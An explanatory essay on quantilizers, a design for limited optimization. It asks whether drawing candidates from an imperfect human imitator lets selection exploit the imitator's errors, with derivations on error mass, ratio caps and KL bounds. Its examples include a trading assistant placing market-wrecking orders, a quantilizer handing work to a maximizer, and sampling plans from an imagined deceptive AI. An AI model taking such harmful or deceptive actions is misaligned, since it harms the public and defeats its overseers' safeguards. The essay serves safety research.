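# Whether selecting from an imperfect human imitator turns a quantilizer into an ordinary optimizer

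## What a quantilizer is and what its safety bound assumes

A quantilizer is a proposed AI system designed to optimize less hard than it could. It scores the actions that some trusted source, usually a human, might take, keeps the best few per cent, and picks one of those at random. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the long-term safety of AI, set out the design in the 2016 workshop paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. Its main attraction is a proof that, under certain assumptions, the expected harm from a quantilizer is at most a fixed multiple of the expected harm from the trusted source, however badly the designers chose the score.

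The proof does not specify where the trusted source comes from. Humans are too slow to supply all the candidate actions a quantilizer sorts through, so a working version would draw them from a machine-learned imitation of humans, which would contain errors. Critics object that picking the high-scoring actions from a flawed imitation is ordinary optimization that selects for the flaws. Whether they are right depends on details of the definition and the proof.

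### Why maximizing a score goes wrong

The designers of an AI system can rarely write down everything they care about, so they write a proxy utility, U, which scores actions but leaves out some of what matters to them. A maximizer takes the action with the highest U, which serves the designers well only if that action is also one they would want. Often it isn't, because a search over many actions turns up whatever raises the score, including actions the designers forgot to rule out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives some harmless examples. A program that learned the boat-racing game Coastrunners by trial and error steered in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. Simulated walkers that evolved for speed grew large legs and fell over.

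Taylor's abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* reprints, gives a higher-stakes example of a maximizer that has the task of making money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose a trading assistant of this kind has expected profit as its U. The hidden cost of an action a, written c(a), is the harm it does that U leaves out. Nearly every order the assistant could place has a hidden cost close to zero. A few would wreck the market, for example by setting off a cascade of automatic selling at other firms, and some of those are extremely profitable. If one of them has the highest expected profit of all the available orders, a maximizer places it.

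Asking a system for less doesn't limit how strange its actions can be if the only requirement is a score threshold. The economist Herbert Simon called accepting any action that clears such a threshold satisficing. Taylor et al. (2016) give the example of a clever system told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers may be to make as many as physically possible, which clears the threshold. A satisficer might also build a maximizer and hand the job over to it. Taylor therefore based the limit on something other than a score threshold.

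### Drawing from the top of a distribution

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible action. In the usual case this is the human distribution, H, where H(a) is the probability that the trusted humans would take action a in the situation at hand. It also needs a number q between 0 and 1. The quantilizer sorts the actions by U and works down from the top until the actions it has passed hold a total probability of q under H. It discards everything below that point and draws one of the survivors at random, in proportion to H. Writing Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a:

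Q(a) = H(a)/q if a lies in the top fraction q, and Q(a) = 0 otherwise.

(One action may straddle the cut-off. It gets whatever probability is left over, which is never more than H(a)/q.)

The top fraction is measured by probability, not by the number of actions. A million bizarre orders that no trader would place take up no room in the top 1%, however well they score. In MIRI's example, a system has to cure cancer. If the base distribution gives low probability to lowering cancer rates by raising the rate of some other terminal illness, a quantilizer is unlikely to choose that plan, even if it scores highest. A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post on the forum LessWrong, worried that a superintelligence could generate thousands of trivial variants of one dangerous action and so crowd out the rest. Under this definition, the variants don't make the action more likely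 to be chosen, because they have to share the probability that humans gave to the original.

In the trading example, suppose the trusted traders, through error or recklessness, place a market-wrecking order with probability 1 in 100,000 at any one decision. Suppose these orders always score in the top 1%, and everything else in the top 1% is a clever but harmless trade. With q = 1/100, the quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action in the top 1% by 100, so it wrecks the market 1 time in 1,000 and makes a clever, harmless trade the other 999 times.

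At q = 1 a quantilizer imitates the traders. As q approaches 0, only the top-scoring action remains, and the quantilizer becomes a maximizer over every action with nonzero probability in the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, compares the acceptable level of risk to a knob. Turning it seems to improve performance but also raises the risk, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. If the wrecking orders are also the most profitable ones, the trading assistant fails at q = 1/100,000, when only wrecking orders are left to choose from.

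A quantilizer can run without listing every action. One commenter under *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests drawing samples from the base distribution to estimate the score that marks the top fraction, then drawing again and rejecting anything below that score. A simpler method, best-of-N, draws N actions and takes the one with the highest score, which comes close to a quantilizer with q = 1/N. An action can be chosen only if it appears among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times its base probability, so N corresponds to the selection factor 1/q. With N = 100, a market-wrecking order turns up about 1 time in 1,000, as before. Performance matches less closely, because about 37% of the time none of the 100 draws falls in the top 1%, and best-of-100 returns an action that an exact quantilizer would have discarded. The computation also grows with N, so a selection factor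 of a million takes about a million proposals for every decision.

### The bound

The safety argument is short. By the definition, no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was under the base distribution:

Q(a) ≤ H(a)/q, for every action a.

Multiply both sides by the hidden cost c(a) and add up over all actions. The left side becomes the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, C(Q), and the right side becomes 1/q times the humans' expected hidden cost, C(H):

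C(Q) ≤ C(H)/q.

A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% therefore has an expected hidden cost at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and one that draws from the top 1% has at most 100 times. If a wrecked market counts as a cost of 1 and nothing else has a hidden cost, the traders' expected hidden cost is 0.00001 per decision and the assistant's is at most 0.001. The assistant's expected cost reaches 0.001 only if all the harmful orders score in the top 1%, and if none of them do, the assistant never places them.

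The result is appealing because its derivation doesn't use U. The bound holds even if the score was designed carelessly or even maliciously, and nobody has to know which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected the apples.

But the bound limits only the ratio of the assistant's expected hidden cost to the traders'. If a wrecked market costs the public $1 billion, the traders' expected hidden cost is $10,000 per decision and the assistant's may be as high as $1 million, so the assistant might not be worth running if its orders earn less than $1 million each. Over 1,000 decisions, the traders have about a 1% chance of wrecking the market at least once, while the assistant's chance could be 63%.

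Those figures assume that each harmful order does its damage alone, but some orders cause harm only in combination. Two orders might each be harmless and in the top 1% for their moment, yet ruinous together. An assistant that quantilizes each decision separately can make that pair 100 × 100 = 10,000 times likelier than it was among the traders. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a commenter under *Explained simply quantilizers* gives successive days of stock trading as a case where correlations between episodes can multiply the harm. One remedy is to treat the whole run of orders as a single action and quantilize over runs, which brings the factor back to 100. Picking from the best 1% of whole runs is also weaker selection than picking every order from the best 1%.

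### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer achieves the highest expected U of any rule that keeps expected hidden cost to at most 1/q times that of H, when the designers know only that the hidden cost is never negative. To guarantee this bound whatever the hidden cost turns out to be, a rule cannot make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under H, because that action might carry all of the hidden cost. Within this limit, a rule maximizes expected U by giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as it can, then the next highest, and so on until the probability runs out, which is what the quantilizer does.

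Carey adds, in restating the theorem, that a rule has no bound on its worst-case expected harm if it gives any probability to an action that H never takes. Such an action could do unlimited harm without affecting the humans' average. Some natural-looking alternatives therefore lose the guarantee, such as maximizing a weighted sum of the score and a measure of human-likeness. When actions form a continuum, that rule picks a single action, and any single action has zero probability under H.

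The optimality result matters most when the designers know little about the hidden cost. The proof assumes the worst case, as if an adversary had chosen which actions carry that cost. Designers who know roughly where the harm lies can do better by writing that knowledge into U or forbidding the harmful actions outright. As one commenter under *Explained simply quantilizers* notes, quantilization fits the case where a knowably safe policy is easy to specify but any information about the cost is hard to specify.

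### Hidden effects that can be good as well as bad

The derivation multiplied an inequality by c(a), which is valid only if c(a) is never negative. Real actions can have hidden benefits that make c(a) negative. For example, a trader's order may make it easier for other people to buy and sell, a benefit the assistant's profit figure ignores. The humans' average may look small only because large harms and large benefits cancel out, and selection by U can keep the harms while dropping the benefits.

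Carey's theorems work out how much this matters. If no action has a hidden benefit greater than some cap b, a bound survives in weaker form:

C(Q) ≤ C(H)/q + b(1 − q)/q.

At q = 1/100, the ceiling is 100 times the humans' expected hidden cost plus 99 times the cap on hidden benefits. Allowing hidden benefits of up to a thousandth of the cost of a wrecked market would raise the trading assistant's ceiling from 0.001 to 0.1, so the guarantee remains useful only if hidden benefits are very small. If hidden benefits are capped but harm is not, the quantilizer still has the best guarantee of any rule.

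Turn the assumption round, so that hidden harm has a limit and hidden benefit has none, and the quantilizer loses its advantage. A maximizer is now sure of the highest available U less the greatest possible harm. An imitator is sure of the humans' average U less their expected hidden cost. Say the best order earns 100, the traders average 10, and their expected hidden cost is at most 1. If no order can do more than 50 of hidden harm, maximizing guarantees 50 and imitating guarantees 9, so the designers should maximize. If an order can do 1,000 of harm, maximizing guarantees only −900, and they should imitate. No quantilizer in between has a better guarantee than the better of these two. (Carey's theorem as printed makes the stronger claim that no rule can beat either figure. That contradicts the maximizer's own guarantee, and the proof supports only the weaker version.)

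When harm and benefit are both unbounded, only exact imitation of the humans keeps a safety guarantee. Any other rule takes some action more often than the humans do and another less often. An adversary can assign an enormous harm to the first action and a benefit to the second that keeps the humans' average loss unchanged. The new rule's expected loss can then be as large as the adversary likes.

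The trading assistant fits the case quantilizers suit fairly well, since a crash is very bad and any one order does only modest unseen good. A system with a broad remit fits much less well, because its ordinary actions have large unforeseen effects, both good and bad. MIRI's list of the weaknesses Taylor pointed out includes that quantilizers do poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Quantilizers may still do better in practice than the theorems guarantee. In Carey's experiments on three simulated tasks, they did best on one where the theory offers no guarantee.

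### A base distribution that is both safe and useful

With q = 1%, the bound allows up to a hundred times the base distribution's expected hidden cost, so it is useful only if that cost is tiny. Taylor et al. call the choice of base distribution the main problem with quantilizers. A random draw from it has to be safe, and a random draw from its top 1% has to be likely to solve the task. These requirements are in tension. If humans would almost never find a solution, the top 1% of what they do is mostly failures. Reaching a solution then takes a much smaller q, which loosens the bound in proportion.

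Someone also has to establish that the expected hidden cost is tiny. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of how to estimate that cost. This is difficult when disasters are rare. To be 95% confident that traders wreck the market less than once in 100,000 decisions, an observer would need a record of about 300,000 decisions without a wreck. A large trading firm might have such a record, but nothing comparable exists for most tasks that people would want to give a powerful AI system.

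### Why an imitator has to stand in for the humans

So far we have assumed that the quantilizer can sample from H. Even defining H requires the designers to choose which sources of variation to include. A particular trader, on a given morning and in a given frame of mind, would almost certainly do one thing, so a perfect prediction of that trader would leave nothing to select among. The variation has to come from different traders, different moods, or different ideas that happen to come to mind. Sampling is still a problem after the designers have defined H. With q = 1/100, the assistant would need about a hundred fresh and independent human decisions for each order it places, and the market would have moved before they arrived. Past records don't solve this, because they typically hold one decision for each past situation and none for the present one. Carey notes the same limit in the experiments,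 where the quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution, not the distribution itself.

The usual answer is to train an imitator, M, a model that learns from records of human decisions to predict what humans would do next and can then easily produce a thousand proposals for a new situation. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an AI that trains a distribution to imitate a human filling in a puzzle, then acts as an approximate quantilizer with that distribution as its base. The imitation already differs from the human because the AI can't solve the puzzle the way the human would. The imitation therefore usually fails to solve it, and the quantilizer is unlikely to do much better unless it is only very weakly constrained to stay close to the imitation.

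People disagree about how hard it is to build a quantilizer in practice. One commenter under *Explained simply quantilizers* thinks it shouldn't be hard to make one out of a language model now, with some loss of performance. A contributor replying to readers of the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Both may be right. Sampling a hundred proposals from a language model and keeping the best is easy, but it takes more work to justify trusting the model's proposals as one would trust those of the humans it imitates.

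The theorem gives no such reason. Nothing in its derivation used the fact that H was human, so it holds with M in the same place:

C(Q) ≤ C(M)/q.

This is true of any imitator, however bad. But the figure on the right is now the imitator's expected hidden cost, while the traders' long and careful record is evidence about C(H), their own expected hidden cost. The two are equal if M predicts the traders exactly. The LessWrong commenter who was optimistic about language models sets the same condition, saying the method works if you trust the model to predict the safe distribution correctly.

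Designers can sample M as often as they like, so they could try to measure C(M) directly. But a person would have to judge each proposal, because U doesn't register the harm they are looking for. Confirming a harm rate below 1 in 100,000 would require judging about 300,000 proposals, and the result would cover only the kinds of situation included in the test.

Human traders place a market-wrecking order once in 100,000 decisions. But the assistant's safety depends on how often M, the human imitator, would propose one, and M may propose kinds of ruinous order that no trader has ever placed. The quantilizer keeps the proposals with the highest U. If M's mistakes are concentrated among those, does the traders' low rate of market-wrecking orders still limit the risk, or has the system become a maximizer that selects M's errors?

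## The argument that selecting from an imitator is ordinary optimization

The case for calling the trading assistant an ordinary optimizer has four premises:

1. The safety bound protects people only as well as the distribution that the system actually samples.
2. An imitator gives some probability to actions that no human would take.
3. Ranking by proxy utility favours some of those actions.
4. A system whose choices depend on such errors is optimizing a proxy against a flawed model.

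Three conclusions could follow. The weakest is that the traders' good record no longer guarantees the assistant's safety. A stronger one is that most of the orders the assistant places will be the imitator's errors. The strongest is that the assistant will behave like a maximizer. People who argue about quantilizers don't always say which conclusion they mean, and each requires quite different evidence.

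### Why a well-trained imitator can still be a bad base distribution

The first premise follows from the bound, which limits the assistant's expected hidden cost to a multiple of C(M), not C(H). One might object that training makes M more like H, so a well-trained imitator should have nearly the same hidden cost as the traders.

But training penalizes some errors much more than others. The usual method rewards an imitator for giving high probability to whatever the humans did next. The penalty is severe if M gives almost no probability to an order that a trader then places, but tiny if M spreads a little probability over orders that no trader places. Suppose M shifts a thousandth of its probability onto market-wrecking orders. Every order the traders really place becomes 0.1% less probable under M, a change that could easily be lost in the noise of training. Yet M now proposes market-wrecking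 orders about 100 times as often as the traders do.

Carey also notes that a trained system only approximates the exact quantilizer the theorem describes, so it may do worse than the guarantee even if the base distribution is perfect.

### Why an imitator leaves room for actions no human would take

Few people dispute that real imitators make errors. *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, a site that collected explanations of AI alignment, argues that most realistic systems can't exactly match human performance in any rich domain, even if they are superhuman in other respects. Language models are built in a way that leaves room for error, because the last step of their calculation never produces a probability of exactly zero.

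A better learning method would not remove the problem. Bayesian learning weighs hypotheses by how well they predicted the evidence, but *Embedded Agency* points out that this gives little assurance of good choices unless the truth is among the hypotheses. Even when it is, the learner needs evidence to reject the wrong hypotheses, and it has little evidence in an unfamiliar situation. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the learner must therefore give meaningful probability to many actions the humans would never take.

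The more serious objection is that such errors may not matter. For example, an imitation trader might round a number oddly or buy slightly too early. In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post by Michael Cohen, a commenter who thinks imitation may be unsafe grants that mistakes in imitating a human may be relatively harmless. But the commenter worries that a learner might mistakenly arrive at superhuman planning, because it may be simpler to describe than human planning with all its limits.

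Cohen answered that the records would immediately eliminate any such hypothesis, because a superhuman planner would have done something drastic and the humans on record did not. The commenter called this a very good argument but imagined that neural networks learn through sudden insights and fill in the details later. A network might then learn to plan before it learned to plan like a human, and it would be dangerous in between.

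Cohen's answer has another gap. The records can eliminate only hypotheses that disagree with them. A hypothesis on which the humans behave normally in every recorded situation and quite differently in a new one fits the records perfectly. (The theorem of Cohen and colleagues about optimizers held close to a Bayesian imitator depends on hypotheses of this kind.)

An imitator might still be safe as long as nobody selects among its proposals. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine and reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction. Cohen has also warned about optimizers that rely on imitators. That warning is compatible with the defence of pure imitation if the danger comes from the selection.

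### Human variation and the learner's uncertainty

Suppose M gives an unusual order a probability of 1%. This could mean that one trader in a hundred would place it. It could also mean that the traders all behave alike, and the imitator's training leaves a 99% probability that none of them would place it and a 1% probability that they all would. If the order has the highest score, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 places it every time. In the first case, that is what one careful trader in a hundred would do, but in the second it is almost certainly something no trader would do.

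The safety argument depends on spread that comes from human variation, but the probabilities in M mix this with spread from the learner's uncertainty. Some imitators separate the two. The one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) keeps a list of candidate human policies, each weighted by how well it has predicted the demonstrator so far. The probabilities within each policy describe human variation, and the weights describe the learner's uncertainty about which policy is right. The imitator considers a policy only if its weight is at least a small fraction, α, of the combined weight of that policy and all the likelier ones. With α at 0.001, the 1% hypothesis about the unusual order is still considered, so the system can detect its conflict with the 99% hypothesis and ask a human.

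Cohen's forum post proposes the simpler approach of keeping only the most probable policy and freezing it. The imitator then no longer shows doubt. In the example, this would also rule out the unusual order, because the remaining policy gives that order no probability. But if that policy is wrong about a new situation, the frozen imitator gives no sign of the error.

If M gives 1% to a ruinous order in each of 100 unfamiliar situations, and the traders would place that order in one of them, then M's rate is correct. A defender of M could therefore say that honest doubt does no harm on average. But the trading example assumed that the traders wreck the market only once in 100,000 decisions. If they are that careful everywhere, 1% is a thousand times too high, and only a great deal of evidence from similar situations would bring it down.

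One reader of Taylor's proposal argued that it faces a dilemma, because a very accurate prediction of a given human leaves almost nothing to select among, while the variation in an inaccurate one reflects the algorithm more than the human.

The two halves can occur together. Suppose M gives 99.9% probability to the order that a particular trader will in fact place and spreads the other 0.1% over alternatives. If all those alternatives score higher, they fill a tenth of the top 1%. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% then places the trader's order 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time it places one of the alternatives, which it can do only because M gave them nonzero probability.

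The reply in the same discussion was that people often fail to take an action because it didn't occur to them, not because they judged it bad. Designers could therefore vary the human's starting conditions and ask what the human would do in each. They could shuffle a list of options, make the room slightly warmer or colder, or suppose that the person had just thought of some random words. The resulting spread of actions would be human variation, because a person would choose each action in some slightly different state.

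This reply answers the first half of the dilemma, at least in principle, because a trader who happens to think of a different trade still judges whether it would hurt the market. Its proposer admitted that it can fail in some cases, for example if the decision is whether to wear a jacket and the designers vary the temperature. For traders, the designers would have to avoid changing anything that affects which order is right, such as prices or news, and it isn't clear that varying what remains would produce much variety.

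The second half of the dilemma is harder to avoid because ordinary records don't show what each trader would have done after thinking of a different word. M therefore has to extrapolate, which adds learner's uncertainty. A firm could run the experiment with real traders and shuffled lists, but it would then need a new safety record for traders under those conditions.

### When high scores and imitator errors go together

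Selection ranks proposals by U. It doesn't rank them by how inhuman they are, so it concentrates errors only if errors tend to score well. Suppose 1 in 200 of M's proposals is something no trader would do, and q = 1/100. The share of errors among the orders placed is then

(1/200) × (chance that an error scores in the top 1%) ÷ (1/100).

If errors score like other orders, 1% of them reach the top 1%, and they remain 1 in 200 of the orders placed. If most errors are blunders and only 1 in 1,000 reaches the top 1%, they fall to 1 in 2,000 of the orders placed, so selection makes the assistant more human-like. If half of the errors reach the top 1%, they make up a quarter of the orders placed.

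Even then they may do no harm. A high-scoring order that no trader would have placed might simply be a good idea that no trader had, and finding such ideas is one reason to build the system. The dangerous errors are those that score well because U leaves out the harm they do. (If every route to a high score is harmful, a quantilizer that samples real humans fails as well, and the fault lies with U.)

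Some of the imitator's errors will probably be dangerous. One reason is that humans often avoid an action because of a cost that U omits. For example, a trader may see that a large, sudden sale would set off automatic selling at other firms and bring in a fortune, and decide against it. The order has high U and high hidden cost, and its probability under H is so low because traders hold back. Trading records typically omit orders that traders considered and rejected. An imitator that learns the traders' methods but only part of their restraint will give such orders more probability than H does.

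Another reason applies when the score is learned. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) describes a method for robots that learn from experience and human corrections, in which a learned function, Q, estimates how well each action will turn out. Choosing whichever action has the highest Q takes the robot outside the region where Q is reliable, so the method compares only two candidates, the robot's current choice and an action from the log, and trains the robot to copy the one with the higher Q. If the trading assistant learned its profit estimates from the same records as M, both M and U may be wrong about orders unlike any in the records. The profit estimates will be far too low for some of these orders and far too high for others, and the quantilizer keeps the ones with estimates that are too high.

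How far ranking by U favours errors therefore depends on the task. Designers can weaken the connection between U and the errors by computing U from something other than the human records, such as a reliable simulator. That corrects inflated scores, but it doesn't help with orders that really are profitable but that traders avoid for other reasons.

### An imitator that can't solve the puzzle

In Taylor's Sudoku example, by contrast, the imitation's errors score badly. The AI can't solve the puzzle by the human's method, so its imitation mostly produces wrong grids. A quantilizer discards many of them, but usually not enough to solve the puzzle.

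For example, suppose the puzzle has 50 blank cells and the imitator fills each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. It then completes the grid about once in 70,000 attempts. A quantilizer with q = 1/100 raises this to about once in 700. To solve the puzzle reliably, it needs a q of about 1/70,000, where the safety bound is about 70,000 times the imitator's expected hidden cost.

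This hardly matters in a Sudoku, because a correct grid is correct however the AI reached it, but most tasks are different. If U checks only part of what the designers want, selection at 1 in 70,000 returns whatever passes the check, and a human-like solution may be rarer under M than some trick that also passes. The imitator's incompetence is harmless in itself, but it gives designers a reason to select much harder.

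Taylor suggests that a remedy like the one in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, an Arbital essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, may be necessary. The essay proposes that the human perform the task in a way that the machine can copy. The human does the task while trying to pass for the machine, the machine tries to pass for the human, and a second AI system tries to tell them apart. Nobody rewards the machine for results, so it has no score to exploit. In the Sudoku case, the human might write out every elimination in steps small enough to imitate easily.

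The scheme requires the human and the machine to share some way of doing the task. In Christiano's example, a human who can only walk and a machine that can only crawl can both move, but they have no shared way of moving. Cohen, commenting under *Just Imitate Humans?*, thought the scheme did no better than plain imitation and might combine the worst of both approaches. The scheme does at least address the right problem in the Sudoku case, since a demonstration that is easier to imitate would improve M's ordinary proposals and reduce the need for hard selection.

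### Imagined authors

An imitator can also err by being too competent. Adam Jermyn, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers a quantilizer that draws from a language model trained on human text. The prompt describes a good person who wants to accomplish some task, and the model continues with that person's plan. Each sample is in effect written by an imagined author, who varies from sample to sample. With a single sample, the author is probably an ordinary decent person, or occasionally someone who only believes they are good.

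Selecting the best of many samples changes which authors the output is likely to come from. The winning plan for a biology problem might come from an imagined biologist more capable than any alive, or from a real one on their best day. It might also come from an imagined deceptive AI pretending to be a good biologist. Jermyn expects stronger selection to favor these unlikely authors more, and doesn't see how to prevent it.

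The effect depends on how common such authors are before selection and how well their plans score. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 samples comes from an imagined deceptive AI, and that half of its plans pass the cutoff however high the designers set it. It then supplies 1 in 2,000 of the selected plans at q = 1/100, and 1 in 20 at q = 1/10,000. Selection can still multiply an author's share by at most 1/q, so if the model produced such an author only once in a trillion samples, one would be unlikely at either setting.

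Jermyn's argument also assumes that the model can write a better plan when imitating a deceptive AI than when imitating a biologist. A weak model can't do this, because its deceptive AI would resemble a film villain, whose plan would score low under a sensible U. The assumption becomes more plausible as models improve, because a capable model may have learned biology that it would leave out when imitating an ordinary biologist.

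One commenter on Jermyn's post thinks the statistical trade-off between safety and selection is fairly unimportant compared with the problem that the training data isn't safe. Human text contains fraud, manipulation and stories about treacherous machines. A model that reproduces them is predicting its data accurately, but the people who wrote that data aren't the trusted humans that the safety argument assumes. This problem matters more for a general language model than for a trading assistant that learns only from vetted traders.

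Another commenter suggested asking only for the work of a pretty good biologist and training the model on its own output, so that its standard for pretty good work slowly rises. That may avoid a sudden jump from human to machine authors. Jermyn found this better than asking directly for superhuman work but not very comforting, since a continuous path could still lead from an average human to a dangerous AI.

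### What each conclusion needs

If nobody has ruled out that M gives harmful orders more probability than the traders do, the traders' record no longer guarantees the assistant's safety. This holds even if M's errors score no better than other proposals. Carey shows that a rule has no worst-case bound if it takes any action the humans never take, and a quantilizer that samples M can be such a rule. Only direct tests of M could then restore a guarantee.

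Most of the orders placed will be errors only if errors fill more than half of the top fraction. At q = 1/100, high-scoring errors must therefore hold more than 0.5% of M's total probability. A good imitator of routine trading might stay well below that, but exceed it in a market unlike any in its records. Safety depends on how often the assistant makes harmful errors, rather than on whether most of its orders are errors. An assistant would be intolerable if 1 order in 100 were an error that wrecked the market, even if the other 99 were what a good trader would do, while one whose orders were mostly harmless oddities could be safe.

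The claim that the assistant behaves like a maximizer needs much more. A maximizer places the highest-scoring order, however improbable that order is under M. If M gives that order a probability of one in a trillion, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 places it with a probability of at most one in 10 billion. The fourth premise obscures this difference because it assumes that a system either optimizes against a flawed model or doesn't, whereas q limits how much a quantilizer does so.

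The limit means little if designers set q so low that only the top-scoring proposals survive, as they would be tempted to do in the Sudoku case, or if M has so little information about a situation that its probabilities are nearly flat. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers, among other decision rules, using a base distribution that makes every option equally likely. Such a base contains no information about what humans would do, so its top 1% is the top 1% of all possible options.

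A quantilizer might also delegate its work to a maximizer. MIRI argues that it will avoid doing so if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. When the base is an imitator, this protection depends on whether M has learned to give such delegation a low probability. Writing a program that trades for the highest possible profit is a short, simple action with a high expected score, and human programmers do write programs of roughly that kind.

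Repetition has a similar effect, because the selection factors of separate decisions multiply. Each order in a long series might look like one a trader would place, while the series as a whole was optimized only for the score.

Without such circumstances, a single mild selection has little optimizing power. One critic describes a quantilizer as practically equivalent to a perfect optimizer whose strategy must fit into log2(1/q) bits, and takes this as a reason to reject the design. At q = 1/100 the limit is less than 7 bits, which is about enough to pick out one proposal among a hundred but far too little to specify a new scheme for manipulating the market. M would already have to propose such a scheme often enough for a hundredfold increase in its probability to matter.

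## How much imitator error voids the bound

The chance that selection picks a ruinous order depends on q and on the exploitable error mass, e, which is the total probability M assigns to harmful actions that score well and that the trusted humans would practically never take. The bound on harm rises with e, and once e reaches q, it no longer limits harm at all.

### The threshold for a single decision

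The threshold is a fresh derivation from the definition of a quantilizer, not a theorem quoted from the literature. A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under M. The same limit applies to any group of actions, so errors with total probability e under M make up at most e/q of what the quantilizer selects. A share can't exceed 1, so

share of exploitable errors among selected actions ≤ min(1, e/q).

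The errors reach this ceiling if they outrank everything else M proposes. If their scores are typical of M's proposals, only a fraction q of them gets into the top fraction q, so their share stays near e.

Suppose the imitator M proposes a market-wrecking order 1 time in 500, and these orders outscore all the others. At q = 1/100 they make up 20% of the orders the assistant places, and at q = 1/500 they make up all of them. Real traders wreck the market once in 100,000 decisions, so with them as the base distribution, the bound at q = 1/100 was 0.1%. If M's market-wrecking orders had typical scores instead, the assistant would wreck the market 1 time in 500, which is still twice that bound.

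The designers presumably want errors to make up only a small fraction of the selection. If they can tolerate a probability t of wrecking a market per decision, e must be at most t × q. For t = 1/1,000 and q = 1/100, that limit is 1 in 100,000, which is the traders' own rate, so M must be at least as safe as the traders it imitates. With the same t and q = 1/1,000, M must be at least ten times safer than they are.

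Best-of-N has a more gradual threshold, because the chance of at least one error among the N draws is 1 − (1 − e)^N. With e = 1/500, best-of-100 wrecks the market up to 18% of the time and best-of-500 up to 63%. It takes about 2,300 draws to reach 99%.

### What remains past the threshold

When e is larger than q and the errors score highest, every order the assistant places is an error. It still isn't a maximizer, because it draws from the errors in the top q in proportion to their probabilities under M instead of always choosing the worst one.

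This can make a large difference if some errors are much worse than others. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 of M's wrecking orders crash one market, at a cost of 1, while the other one sets off a worldwide depression, at a cost of 1,000, and also has the highest score. M proposes wrecking orders 1 time in 500, as before, and q = 1/500. The assistant causes the depression 1 time in 1,000 and an ordinary crash the rest of the time, for an expected cost of about 2. A maximizer causes the depression every time, for a cost of 1,000.

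An assistant that crashes a market with every order is useless, even if its expected cost is 500 times lower than a maximizer's. The protection also weakens as q shrinks. At q = 1/500,000, the top fraction consists entirely of depression orders, so the assistant does what the maximizer does.

### A cap on how much M can overstate

e is a property of M, so the traders' record limits e only if M is close to H in some suitable sense. The rules below are also new derivations from standard inequalities.

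The most useful kind of closeness is a cap on the ratio M/H. If M never gives any action more than r times the probability that the humans do, then Q(a) ≤ M(a)/q ≤ r × H(a)/q, and therefore

C(Q) ≤ r × C(H)/q.

The safety argument carries over, with a selection factor of r/q instead of 1/q. If r = 2, the assistant's ceiling at q = 1/100 rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. If M proposes wrecking orders 1 time in 500, r is at least 200, which gives the 20% found above. Capping r also rules out anything the humans would never do, since r times zero is zero.

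Ordinary training doesn't produce such a cap. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) points out that nothing limits how far a language model's log-probability for a word can exceed the true one. If traders never place some order and M gives it one chance in a trillion, the ratio of M's probability to the true one is infinite.

A cap that rarely fails would be enough. Suppose M exceeds the cap only on a set of actions with total probability s under M. That set adds at most s/q to the chance of a wreck, so s has to be far below q. But someone would have to show that s is this small for actions that hardly ever appear in the records.

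The imitator that Cohen and colleagues describe in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* achieves r = 1 in theory. It keeps a set of plausible human policies and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one policy puts a wrecking order at 1 in 500 and another at 1 in 100,000, the imitator uses 1 in 100,000. M therefore never exceeds H as long as the true human policy is in the set. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the system uses the remainder to ask a human for help. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute this imitator, and if its action probabilities added up to less than q, a quantilizer would have too little to select from without breaking its own limit.

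### Total variation distance

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that M and H give to any group of actions. If it is 0.002, M might give wrecking orders up to 0.002 more probability than the traders do, so e can increase by the full distance.

An error of 0.2% would usually be small for a system that only imitates, but selection at q = 1/100 can raise it to 20%. To keep the assistant's rate of wrecks within twice the original ceiling, the error would have to be no more than 1 in 100,000.

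The limit on expected cost also requires a limit on how bad one order can be. If no order costs more than D, a distance of v adds at most v × D/q to the assistant's expected hidden cost. Without a limit on D, even a tiny v can add an enormous cost. A ratio cap avoids this problem because it limits the probability of each harmful action in proportion to how often humans take it.

### KL divergence, which training reduces

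Training aims at a third measure, the KL divergence from H to M:

KL(H||M) = sum over actions of H(a) × ln(H(a)/M(a)).

The KL divergence from the human distribution to the imitator M is the average, over the actions humans take, of how much M understates each action's log probability. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Actions that humans never take add nothing to the average directly, but any probability M gives them leaves less for the actions humans do take.

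That gives a limit, though a weak one. Let B be a set of actions that humans never take. All of H's probability lies outside B, where M has only 1 − M(B) to spread around. Even if M spreads it perfectly, it understates every human action by that factor, so KL(H||M) is at least −ln(1 − M(B)). Turning this round,

M(B) ≤ 1 − exp(−KL(H||M)).

No better limit is possible from KL alone. An M that copies the traders perfectly 99% of the time and proposes a ruinous order the other 1% has a KL of almost exactly 0.01 nats. A quantilizer with q = 1/100 would place only ruinous orders if those scored highest.

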